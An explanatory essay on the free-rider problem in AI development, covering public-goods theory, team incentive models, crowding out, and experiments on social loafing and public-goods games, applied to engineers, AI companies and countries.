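# Incentives to Speed Up AI Development and the Free-Rider Problem Among Its Contributors

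## What is the free-rider problem, and where does it arise in AI development?

The free-rider problem arises when a group would gain from producing something together, but each member does better by leaving the work to the others. Economists and philosophers have studied it in taxation, trade unions, pollution and national defense. It also applies to the development of artificial intelligence (AI), where the contributors are the people whose work, money or skill advances the technology, most of them engineers and researchers at AI companies. Suppose that their work benefits society, so that getting useful AI a month earlier would bring better medicine and less drudgery to many people. An engineer who works through a weekend to speed it up gives up all of that free time, while nearly all of the benefit goes to strangers. The engineer may therefore choose not to work the weekend, even while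 fully believing in the project.

Some people reject the assumption that AI development benefits society, or accept it only for development at a careful pace. For them, the contribution in short supply is restraint. A company that delays a model in order to test it gives up sales, while everyone, including its rivals, shares in any safety gained from the delay. The philosopher Garrett Cullity (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of contribution in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. In "resource contribution" cases, people give up something of their own to create a good that would not otherwise exist, as volunteers for military service do. In "constraint" cases, they hold back from acts that do harm when many people do them, such as polluting. Working long hours on a new model is a contribution of resources, and slowing down is a constraint. People can supply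 too little of either, so the same theory can be used to argue for faster or slower AI development. Which argument is right depends on how AI affects people, and studying free-riding can't settle that.

### Public goods and groups

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. The American economist Paul Samuelson first stated the idea formally in 1954, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. His definition of what he called collective consumption goods included only the first condition. Richard Musgrave added the second in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. A streetlight meets both conditions, and a grain of rice meets neither. A film in a cinema meets only the first, because one person's viewing leaves plenty for the next but the cinema can turn people away.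 Fish in the sea meet only the second, because any boat can catch them but each catch leaves fewer.

These boundaries change with technology and law. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to any radio broadcast, but digital transmission now lets broadcasters exclude people who do not pay. In AI, a published discovery about how to train a model is close to a pure public good, while access to a finished commercial model is a service that its owner sells by subscription and can withdraw. The common claim that "AI is a public good" is therefore not of much use unless the writer specifies which part of AI they mean.

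Public goods are one source of externalities, which are gains or losses that a choice causes to people who had no part in making it. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the neighbor's orchard, and a factory's smoke dirties the neighbor's washing. The beekeeper cannot bill the neighbor and the factory does not pay for the damage, so a market tends to produce too little of what helps outsiders and too much of what hurts them. Charging people what they say a public good is worth to them does not solve the problem, because they can pretend to want it less than they do and hope that others will pay. Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's observation that each person has a selfish interest in giving such "false signals".

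Samuelson wrote about public spending. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) extended the reasoning to groups of every kind. He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on their common interest unless someone coerces them or rewards them separately for contributing. This contradicted an assumption that most social scientists of his day made without noticing it. Olson added that the argument holds even when the members agree unanimously about the goal and how to reach it. An AI workforce may therefore give less than full effort even if everyone in it sincerely believes in the goal. Olson's two exceptions, coercion and separate rewards, also cover most of the remedies that people have proposed, from bonuses and dismissal to the imagined threat of punishment by a future AI.

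In small groups, by contrast, Olson found that members may supply some of the good voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the largest member tends to carry more than its share. David Hume had made a similar observation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail without him, but among a thousand people, each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

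### A worked example with four players

Economists study the problem in the laboratory with a simple game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version whose numbers are easy to follow. Four people each hold 20 tokens. Each decides, at the same moment as the others, how many to keep and how many to give to a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they gave anything. In symbols, a player who starts with *y* tokens and gives *g* ends up with

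*y* − *g* + 0.4 × (total tokens in the pot).

If all four players give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot holds 60 tokens and each player receives 0.4 × 60 = 24. The player who gave nothing also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44.

The choice that faces a single player looks like this, if the others each give all or nothing:

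| Number of others who give all 20 | Result of giving all 20 | Result of keeping all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a player ends up with 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by giving them all away. For each token given, the player gets back only 0.4, a loss of 0.6 regardless of what the others do. Giving only some of the tokens still loses 0.6 on each one. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice for a player whatever the others do.

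The group, however, gains from each token given. The token returns 0.4 to each of four people, or 1.6 in all, so the group's total rises by 0.6. Fehr and Gächter state the general condition that the return to the giver must be below 1 and the return to the whole group above 1. Any pair of returns that meets this condition sets the individual's interest against the group's. The conflict is sharper in larger groups. If the 1.6 were split equally among a thousand people, the giver would get back 0.0016.

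An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. When nobody gives, the players are at an equilibrium, because anyone who alone started giving everything would drop from 20 tokens to 8. If everyone gives everything, anyone who alone stopped would rise from 32 tokens to 44, so that is not an equilibrium. This is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's dominant strategy leads to a result that they all like less than mutual cooperation. This analysis assumes that players care only about their own tokens, which is a strong assumption about people.

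The tokens can represent different things. If they are spare hours and the pot is the earlier arrival of useful AI, a player who keeps the tokens is an engineer taking it easy, and the group gets AI later than it would like. If the 20 tokens are instead the profit from releasing a model at once, and giving them up means delaying the release for safety tests that lower the risk for everybody, the player who keeps them is the one moving fast. The table is the same in both cases. Whether an hour of work on a more powerful model adds to the pot or takes from it depends on the work's net effect on other people.

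Some free-rider problems are not prisoner's dilemmas, because not contributing is the best choice only when enough others contribute. Cullity gives the example of a police force that millions of people fund. Each of them might prefer not to pay, but if there were no police, the same person might gladly join a local vigilante group, because when there are few contributors, one person's effort makes a real difference to their own safety. Free-rider problems in AI development may also be of this kind, since there are a handful of leading companies and two or three leading countries.

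### Engineers, companies and countries

The same situation can be a free-rider problem for one set of players and not for another. Cullity counts climate change as a free-rider problem among nations that persist over centuries, but not among living individuals, because much of the harm from one generation's emissions falls on people not yet born. In AI development, the players may be engineers in a company, companies in an industry, or countries.

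For an engineer, the shared good may be faster useful AI, as in the case of the lost weekend. Wages are one of Olson's separate rewards, so the token game fits only the effort that wages don't reward. The shared good may also be safety research. An engineer who spends a month building a test that every other team can run keeps little of the benefit, and may fall behind on work that earns promotion. A third possibility is restraint, for which John Stuart Mill described a close parallel in 1848. The political theorist Russell Hardin retells it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *The Free Rider Problem*. Mill supposed that all workers would be better off with a nine-hour day than with a ten-hour one, but that each would gain by working the tenth hour if most others stopped at nine. Only a law could then secure the shorter day. Engineers who all think that their company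 is moving too fast could be in the same position, because one who slows down alone loses standing and a colleague does the work.

The argument that companies under-supply speed is weaker than it looks, because a company can keep much of what it discovers to itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of competing labs, considers what would happen if every lab immediately published whatever made its models more capable. All labs would work from a common frontier, and none could improve its own odds of winning by doing more research than the rest, so each would do less. When labs keep their research private, doing more of it can put them ahead, which gives them a reason to hurry.

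Safety research fits the public-good pattern better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that actors have an incentive to free-ride on one another's safety investments even when they all agree that the measures are worthwhile. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) emphasizes exploratory research, which companies are likely to do too little of because the one that does it pays a large up-front cost and its findings spill over to others. Companies also escape some of the harm their products cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the harm to victims of fake intimate images made with AI, which isn't reflected in the product's price.

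However, competition can also increase spending on safety, depending on who gets the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier's safety training benefits every agency, but the supplier may do too little of it because the fees it can negotiate do not capture the full gain. An agency's own additional training benefits only that agency, by reducing the cost of accidents and helping it compete with its rivals. In the model, competition generally pushes such businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The paper covers everyday failures, such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

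The philosopher Tim Juvshik discussed restraint among AI companies in a 2023 article, *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*. On March 22 of that year, thousands of researchers and technology leaders had signed an open letter asking labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Juvshik compared the pause to paying for a city's subway. Every resident wants the subway but would rather ride without paying. Similarly, everyone has an interest in careful AI research, but a company that paused would make a sacrifice while the others carried on, got ahead, and later enjoyed the safer technology along with the rest of society. OpenAI wrote that April that powerful AI needed regulation, but continued rolling out GPT-4. Juvshik concluded that good intentions would not be enough and that governments needed rules backed by penalties.

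The argument is sound in outline, but it conflates two goods, AI and safety. Juvshik calls AI itself a public good because of what it could do in medicine and in dangerous jobs. On that premise, the free rider would be the company that stops work and waits for others to finish. His conclusion follows only if the shared good is safety. Even then, if one company pauses and all the others continue, the pause may add little safety, leaving the others with no benefit to free-ride on. Cullity counts this as a free-rider problem without any free riding, because the good is never produced. The lead that the other companies gain comes at the expense of the one that paused, which is why models of company races treat it separately.

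Juvshik extended the point to countries. He wrote that if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could free-ride by continuing their own programs, much as countries can keep emitting carbon dioxide while others cut back under the Paris Agreement, which nobody can enforce. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, consider whether AI technology itself is a global public good, given its possible uses against disease and climate change. They observe that export restrictions undercut this idea by dividing the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots", and they find a stronger case for treating AI safety as a global public good. Yet a country that shares its safety methods may also give away some capability, because the two are hard to separate. This gives governments a reason for secrecy in addition to the usual temptation to free-ride.

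How badly countries under-supply a good depends on how many of them have to act. AI Impacts (2016) drew on a scheme by the economist Scott Barrett, who sorted global public goods by the kind of action that produces them. Defense against asteroids requires a single best effort, which one capable country can make for everyone and probably would, out of self-interest. In terms of the token game, that country gets back more than 1 for each token it gives, so it gives regardless of what the others do. AI Impacts placed the technical problem of keeping a very powerful AI under control in this class, so long as countries were not racing. Nuclear non-proliferation is a good of mutual restraint, which exists only while countries refrain from something that each may want to do. AI Impacts put in that class a promise by governments not to seize the benefits of such an AI for themselves, since the lack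 of such a promise could set off a race. The analysis assumed that governments would lead development, whereas companies lead it today. The distinction still applies, because one country can pay for safety research that all the others use, but restraint depends on each country's own choice.

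## Why might an engineer who believes in the project hold back effort?

In the token game, the giver loses the same amount on every token, so a self-interested player gives nothing. At work, each extra hour is harder to give than the last. The first in a week is easy, the tenth means missing dinner with the family, and the thirtieth is miserable. In a simple model of teamwork that includes this increasing difficulty, people make some effort, but far less than would be best for them as a group.

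Suppose a team has *N* members, and each hour that someone works beyond their contract creates value *b*. The team splits that value equally, so each member gets *b*/*N* from every extra hour anyone works. The burden of working *e* extra hours is *ce*²/2, where *c* measures how fast the work becomes unpleasant. The next hour adds a burden of roughly *ce*, which grows with the number of extra hours the person has already worked.

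An engineer who cares only about their own payoff works until the next hour costs as much as it brings in. That happens when *ce* = *b*/*N*, or

*e* = *b*/(*cN*).

The whole team, however, gains the full *b* from that hour. The efficient level of effort, which maximizes the team's total gain, is therefore *e* = *b*/*c*. The engineer supplies 1/*N* of it, or 1 percent in a team of 100.

Suppose an extra hour of work creates $100 and *c* is $10. The efficient level is then ten extra hours a week. If all 100 engineers work them, each receives $1,000 and bears a cost of $500, for a net gain of $500. But an engineer's own share of an hour's value is only $1, so each works just six extra minutes, for a net gain of $9.95. An engineer who worked the full ten hours while the others worked six minutes would receive an extra $9.90 and bear an extra cost of almost $500. As in the token game, low effort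 is a dominant strategy, because engineers receive $1 for each hour they work, whatever the others do.

### Adding altruism

Most people who believe in a project care at least a little about the others who benefit from it. Let *a* be the weight that an engineer gives to a dollar gained by a colleague, compared with a dollar of their own. An hour's work now brings the engineer *b*/*N* directly, plus *a* times the *b*/*N* that goes to each of the *N* − 1 colleagues. Effort as a fraction of the efficient level becomes

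1/*N* + *a*(1 − 1/*N*).

With *N* = 100 and *a* = 0.1, the fraction is 0.01 + 0.099, or 10.9 percent. An engineer who values a colleague's dollar at ten cents works about 65 minutes instead of six. Making the team larger barely lowers the fraction further. It is 10.1 percent in a team of 1,000 and never falls below 10 percent.

The same is true when the benefit goes to the whole of society. Suppose that an hour of work on AI creates $1,000 of value, spread evenly over eight billion people. The engineer's own share is about one eighty-thousandth of a cent, so self-interest gives no reason to work the hour. But an altruist cares about the total benefit, which is $1,000 however many people share it. With *a* = 0.1, the hour is worth $100 to the engineer, who works ten extra hours a week. The efficient level also rises, to 100 extra hours a week. Nobody could work that much on top of a full-time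 job, so the cost formula stops being realistic well before that point.

A committed altruist therefore has little reason to slack just because many people share the benefit. Doubting that an hour of their own work will make any difference is a stronger reason to hold back. If a colleague would have fixed the same bug by Thursday, fixing it on Tuesday gains two days at most. Let *p* be the chance that an hour changes anything. An engineer who values everyone's gains as much as their own (*a* = 1) will work only *pb*/*c*. In the team of 100, if *p* is 1 percent, this engineer works six minutes, the same as the selfish engineer.

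If the engineer is right about *p*, six minutes is the efficient amount, and nobody is free-riding. But people can easily get *p* wrong when progress comes in jumps. Suppose a product launch slips by whole weeks, a week is worth $10,000, and an extra hour of work has a 1 in 100 chance of saving a week. Most extra hours achieve nothing, but each is worth $100 on average. An engineer who rounds the small chance down to zero will stop too early because of an arithmetic mistake, not selfishness.

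### Why sharing out the profits does not solve it

Instead of splitting a team's earnings equally, a company could give some people larger shares, or pay a bonus when the total passes a target. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, the economist Bengt Holmstrom (1982) considered companies that see only the team's total output and not who did what. He proved that no rule that always pays out exactly what the team earns can make the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

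*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof step by step. In the example above, an engineer who works nine extra hours instead of ten avoids fatigue worth $95 and reduces the team's earnings by $100. To make that unattractive, the engineer's pay must fall by at least $95. The company cannot tell who skipped the hour, so it has to cut everyone's pay by that much, a total of $9,500. But the team has earned only $100 less, so a rule that pays out everything can take only $100 from the 100 engineers together, which is too little to deter them all. This reasoning doesn't depend on pay rising smoothly with output, so it also rules out bonuses that start at a threshold, as long as the team still divides up everything it earns.

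The solution is to withhold some of the money from the team. In a simple scheme Border describes, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient total and nothing if it falls short. The bonuses must exceed each member's cost of effort but add up to less than the output. In the example, the company could promise each engineer $900 if the team produces $100,000. An engineer who expects the others to do their part can work ten hours and come out $400 ahead, or slack and get nothing.

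The scheme has weaknesses. No engineer can reach the target alone, so if they all expect one another to slack, doing nothing is also an equilibrium. The contract has replaced a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, a game that has both a good and a bad equilibrium because cooperating is worthwhile only if the others cooperate too. Someone outside the team must also take the money when the target is missed, or the members would be tempted to share it. Holmstrom saw this as a role for the owner, and as an advantage of companies with outside owners over partnerships that divide everything among the partners. But the owner would then profit from a near miss, keeping $99,999 if the team fell a dollar short.

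Economists have found exceptions to Holmstrom's result. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, proposed a "massacre" contract for people who dislike risk, which punishes all but one member of the team when output is low. The remaining member can receive what the others lose, so no money leaves the team, and the fear of being punished can be enough to keep everyone working. An engineer seems unlikely to accept that contract. *Joint Production in Teams* describes a gentler exception for teams whose output has several dimensions, such as a model's speed and its accuracy. If each of 100 members chooses a single kind of effort, two separate measures of output are generally enough for an efficient rule that pays out everything, because a shortfall in only one measure gives some information about who slacked.

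A more direct answer is to watch people work. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. No one can tell from the weight of the loaded cargo how hard each man worked. Their solution was a monitor who observes the workers, sets their pay and can dismiss them. To keep the monitor from slacking, they proposed that the monitor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. On this view, companies with bosses exist partly because someone has to watch joint work. Holmstrom's owner, by contrast, only has to observe the total output and collect the money when that output is too low.

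Alchian and Demsetz recognized that effort is easier to monitor on a loading dock than in a law office, where a person staring out of the window may be hard at work. AI research is more like the law office. A company can count an engineer's hours or lines of code, but a researcher who spends a month showing that a promising idea fails may have saved the company a lot of money without producing anything it can count. The harm from slacking depends on how workers' tasks fit together. In Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm*, workers specialize in separate tasks, and one person's slacking can badly damage the product. Hidden slacking limits the size of such a firm only when the owner can observe only the team's output. When the owner can see what each worker produces, firms tend to be large and offer only weak incentives.

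### Doing less because others do more

In the team model, an hour of work is worth the same however much the others have done, but in practice its value often depends on their work. Someone who wants a job finished may work less on finding that colleagues have nearly finished it. Economists call this crowding out, and the standard account is Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986).

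Suppose an engineer cares about two things, free time and the total number of hours that go into a project. The engineer has 50 spare hours in a month, colleagues are giving 10 hours to the project, and the engineer would like to split the combined 60 equally between free time and the project. The engineer therefore keeps 30 hours and gives 20, which brings the project's total to 30. If the company then imposes five hours of compulsory overtime on the engineer, the engineer's spare hours fall to 45 and the hours already going into the project rise to 15, but the combined total is still 60. The engineer now volunteers 15 hours instead of 20, and the project gets the same 30 hours as before.

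In terms of money, if a tax on donors pays for the good they were donating to, they will cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this among the results that startled economists when the BBV paper appeared, along with the finding that moving income from one giver to another leaves the total unchanged. Both results have limits. If the company imposed 25 hours of overtime, the project would already have 35 hours, more than the engineer wanted. The engineer would volunteer nothing but could not take hours back, so the total would rise. Similarly, the BBV paper found that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors has no effect, but a larger one can change who contributes and therefore the total.

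Crowding out is milder if a colleague freely gives ten more hours. The combined total rises to 70, and the engineer wants 35 of those hours to go to the project, so the engineer gives 15 instead of 20. The project therefore gains only five of the ten extra hours. An engineer who joins a well-staffed project because it is important may partly replace effort that others would have made.

Real donors behave less neatly. Studies of charities found that private giving fell by much less than the theory predicted when governments spent more on the same cause. To explain this, the economist James Andreoni proposed in 1989 that people also get a "warm glow" from the act of giving. The child who gets a meal is equally well fed whoever paid for it, but only the person who paid gets the glow. One way to write this is to let a person's satisfaction include

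α ln(*G*) + β ln(*g*),

where *G* is the total that everybody gives, *g* is the person's own gift, and α and β are the strengths of altruism and warm glow. An extra dollar adds α/*G* through the first term and β/*g* through the second. As others give more, *G* grows and the first gain shrinks toward zero, while the second stays the same. In a large enough project, warm glow is the only motive left at the margin.

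*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) tested this prediction by pairing each participant with a child whose house had been badly damaged by fire. The participant could give money to the American Red Cross to buy books for that child, and the only other money for the books came from the researchers. When the researchers gave more at the participants' expense, smaller gifts from participants canceled out 97 percent of the increase if the researchers had been giving little, and 82 percent if they had been giving a lot. Giving therefore became less sensitive to what others gave, as the warm-glow theory predicts. Even so, the researchers estimated that warm glow was on average less than one-twentieth as strong as altruism, and only 9 percent of participants gave purely for the glow.

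An engineer among thousands, on a project that already has billions of dollars, cannot see exactly what their work adds, as a participant can when they are one of two sources of books for one child. If the theory holds at that scale, the engineer's extra hours depend more on pride in having helped build something than on concern for its users. Pride can keep people working where altruism alone would not, but it is a poor guide to which work matters, because an engineer can take pride in a visible contribution that someone else would have made anyway.

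### Is AI progress a sum, a best shot or a weakest link?

So far we have assumed that the shared result depends on the sum of everyone's effort. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods depend instead on the smallest contribution, as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, or on the largest, as when many people search for a cure and one success is enough. He showed that people under-supply weakest-link goods less severely than ordinary ones, and best-shot goods more severely. Later experiments, described in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, supported this.

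Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models teams of programmers whose joint effort determines whether a computer system works. Each hour of work is the same burden to a person but adds less to the system's reliability than the hour before. When reliability depends on the team's total effort, the person who gains most from the system relative to the burden of working does all the work, and everyone else free-rides. If the members are identical, their total effort stays the same as the team grows, even though the efficient amount rises. Choosing effort in turn can make things worse, because a programmer who moves first can do nothing and leave the job to a colleague who would rather do it than see the system fail.

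When a project depends on its weakest link, harder-working colleagues can't make up for one person's low effort. If one programmer leaves a hole in the system's defenses, the others' careful work is wasted, so each has a reason to match the rest. There are many equilibria, from no effort up to some maximum. In Varian's model with identical programmers, the best equilibrium is also the efficient level of effort, whatever the size of the team. But the programmers have no reason to work harder than the least motivated among them. Hirshleifer thought people act so unselfishly in disasters because disasters resemble weakest-link situations, in that a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

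AI progress contains all three. For improvements in method, the evidence leans toward a best shot. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to reach the same performance. Most single changes improved training efficiency by a factor of less than two. Together, the changes they tested improved it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The improvements overlapped, so each one added less when others were already in place.

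Two changes mattered far more. One was the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the other was a better rule for dividing computing power between making a model larger and training it on more data. Measured on a scale that counts every doubling equally, the two account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct at 2023 levels of computing power. The exact share is uncertain because it was extrapolated to much larger models from experiments on models with at most about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it is good evidence that a few ideas produced most of the gains.

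A few ideas can turn out to matter far more than the rest, but no one knows in advance who will have them. A month of research is therefore like an hour of work with a 1 in 100 chance of saving a week. It will very likely change nothing, but it could be worth a great deal. Researchers are strongly tempted to leave the search to others unless the discoverer keeps some of the reward.

Good ideas also need computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing power used, so the same idea is worth more to a rich company than to a poor one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods improve AI only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. Progress then depends on the weakest link, whether that is methods or computing power. If the company is waiting for chips,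 even a brilliant researcher adds nothing by working late, while an extra hour of work on the data center would help.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) mentions that secrecy may slow the spread of better methods. A discovery that the company keeps secret may also benefit society less than the engineer thinks, particularly if a rival was about to make it anyway.

For most engineers, most of the time, the project's progress is probably best described as the sum of everyone's effort. They fix bugs, clean data and run tests, and their colleagues could cover for them. The days before a release can be different, when one unfinished component holds up everyone else and nobody can cover for its owner. Speed and safety can also depend on effort in different ways, since one brilliant team may be enough to make AI much more capable, but carelessness in any team may cause an accident.

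### Other reasons to stop working

An engineer who goes home at six may be free-riding or may have another reason to leave. The engineer is free-riding only if they would stay another hour in return for the full value of that hour's work to everyone.

Fatigue is the most obvious reason. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalyzed records from British munitions factories in the First World War, where weeks of 70 hours or more were common. Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. For a given number of hours, going without a day of rest cut output by about 10 percent. Pencavel estimated that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

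Free-riding is an unlikely explanation, because the factories paid most of these workers by the piece, so anyone who slacked lost wages. Pencavel based these estimates on only 122 weekly observations, mostly of women doing repetitive physical work, so they don't show after how many hours a programmer's judgment begins to fail. But workers who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the records, so the true effect of long hours may have been worse than he estimated. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel also examined the weeks before and after a long one, on the hypothesis that people without time to recover do worse work later. An engineer who gives up a weekend may do worse work the following week.

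The team model assumes that every hour is equally productive. If the value of an extra hour instead falls to zero at some point, even a perfect altruist should stop before that point. Going from 50 hours a week to 70 could make an engineer look more committed while adding almost nothing to the project.

Other duties can also justify going home. An extra hour at the office may take away a child's hour with a parent, or leave a sick relative alone. The loss then falls on other people as well as the engineer, and an altruist should count it. Someone who turns down overtime to volunteer at a hospital is serving the public in another way.

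An engineer may believe in a project and still have doubts about speeding it up. Suppose that an extra hour of work to speed it up has a 90 percent chance of doing $100 of good and a 10 percent chance of doing $1,000 of harm. The engineer can truthfully say that the work will probably help people, but each extra hour does $10 of harm on average, so the efficient number of extra hours is zero. Higher pay might persuade the engineer to work the extra hour, but the expected harm would still outweigh the expected good. A manager who sees only that the engineer is working less cannot tell whether the reason is doubt, laziness, exhaustion or a family commitment.

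## Do people in teams hold back in practice?

Psychologists call it social loafing when people try less hard in a group than they do alone. They test for it by having the same person do the same task both ways, which rules out many other reasons for low effort. Economists instead have people play the token game for real money.

### Social loafing

The French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann asked people to pull on a rope as hard as they could, alone or in groups, and measured the force. One person averaged 63 kilograms. Eight people together pulled 248 kilograms, 49 percent of their combined solo strength, according to *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979).

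A group pulling a rope can lose force even if nobody slacks, because people pull at slightly different moments or in different directions. In 1974, Ingham and colleagues removed this problem by blindfolding people who were pulling alone and letting them believe that others were pulling too. People pulled at 90 percent of their solo strength when they thought they had one partner, and at 85 percent when they thought they had two to six. But people who believed they were pulling alone could also assume that the others were watching, and may have tried harder because of it.

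Latané and colleagues kept the audience constant and asked 36 male students, in groups of six, to shout as loudly as possible. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of other people shouting. On some trials, the researchers told one student that others would shout with him, but he actually shouted alone. Students who thought they had one partner shouted at 82 percent of their solo intensity, and those who thought they had five shouted at 74 percent. When all six shouted together, the sound per person fell to 36 percent of the solo level, but the researchers attributed about half of that loss to poor coordination, such as sound waves canceling out.

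The researchers suggested that the students may have expected the others to slack, or may have settled for a noise that seemed loud enough. Their third explanation is essentially the team model, except that the reward is credit for the noise instead of money. The students also had reason to save their voices for the trials in which the experimenters could measure them individually.

Later studies found loafing in many other tasks. In *Social Loafing*, Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies and found that people working collectively made less effort than people working alone, by 0.44 standard deviations on average, which means that about two-thirds of the people working alone tried harder than the average group member. Loafing shrank or disappeared when others could evaluate each person's work, when people cared about the task, and when they thought their contribution was unique or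 their partners would do badly.

In a more recent review, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) set out to cover research on both gains and losses of effort. They combined 622 comparisons between individual work and teamwork and found that teamwork had no overall effect on effort. People worked harder or less hard in teams depending on whether the team needed their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with teammates.

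Unlike Karau and Williams, Torka and colleagues found no sign that a meaningful task protects against loafing, so people who believe in their project may still loaf. They also found that people who worked harder in a team reported it, but people who slacked did not. A company may therefore fail to detect loafing if it asks its engineers whether they are giving their best.

Teamwork can increase effort in sport. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, reanalyzed 302,576 swimming performances in individual and relay races and found evidence that people try harder in relays. A relay team needs all of its swimmers, and everyone can see who swam slowly. An engineer who is the only person able to finish a component before a release is in a similar position, but one of forty people cleaning data is more like the students shouting in headphones.

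### Contributions to a common pot

When people play the token game in the laboratory, they typically give 40 to 60 percent of their tokens in the first round. Contributions then fall from round to round, and by the last round about 70 percent of players give nothing.

Some people may keep contributing even as the average falls. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* describes data from 27 rounds of one-shot games without punishment. The average contribution fell from 6.53 tokens in the first round to 1.64 in the ninth and 1.07 in the last. But 21 percent of participants still gave something in the last round, down from 59 percent in the first. The decline isn't always steady. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a 40-round game in which some groups had no means of punishing or criticizing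 each other. Their contributions fell at first, recovered about halfway through, and then fell again.

Many people's giving depends on what they expect from others. In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked players how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. About a third were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found broadly the same pattern. Conditional cooperation was the most common behavior, free-riding was frequent, and very few people gave a fixed positive amount regardless of the others.

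However, many people fit different labels in different games. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had 290 people play eight two-person games in which one player moves first and the other can respond. If both cooperated, each earned 500 points. A second player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 600 or 800 and left the partner with between 20 and 180. Depending on the payoffs, between 27 and 48 percent of people chose to cooperate only if their partner did. More than 70 percent changed strategy at least once across the eight games. People were more likely to return cooperation when betrayal gained them less and when it hurt the partner more.

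In a second experiment with 64 games, Baader and colleagues found that 12 percent of second players always responded selfishly to cooperation and 6 percent always returned it. Using a statistical model of the players' choices, they estimated that 66 percent of second players gave significant positive weight to their partner's earnings. This weight corresponds to the altruism weight *a* in the team model.

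*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* sets out two rival explanations for why giving declines even though so many people care about others. The first is that conditional cooperators start out hopeful, then cut back in disappointment when others give less than they expected. The second, which the paper favors, is that people gradually learn which choice earns them the most. If the first is right, a company could restore disappointed cooperators' effort by showing them that their colleagues are working hard. This would do nothing for someone who has learned that they earn more by slacking.

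Average giving also varies widely with the rules. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 sets of conditions with 7,100 participants recruited online. In games without punishment, people gave 73 to 74 percent of their tokens on average. That is much more than in the classic experiments, but some of these games let players chat or reward one another, and some put everyone's tokens in the pot at the start, so that free-riding meant taking them out. Earlier experiments had already found that people give more when they can talk, when they stay in the same group, and when each token returns more to the giver. Engineers at AI companies talk throughout the day and work with the same people for months, so they meet the first two conditions.

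### Garment workers and supermarket cashiers

Laboratory games last about an hour, and the players usually never meet again. In *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003) studied a California garment plant that switched from paying each worker for her own output to paying small teams for their joint output. Productivity rose by 14 percent on average, although the team model predicts slower work under team pay. Highly productive workers tended to join teams first, even though many of them lost pay by doing so.

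Some team members may still have been free-riding. Teams changed how the work was organized and let members help each other and share what they knew, and these gains may have hidden some loss of effort. The increase was largest in the earliest teams and shrank as more of the plant joined, so a company that forces everyone into teams may benefit less than one that starts with volunteers. Still, any loss of effort from free-riding was smaller than the gains from working together.

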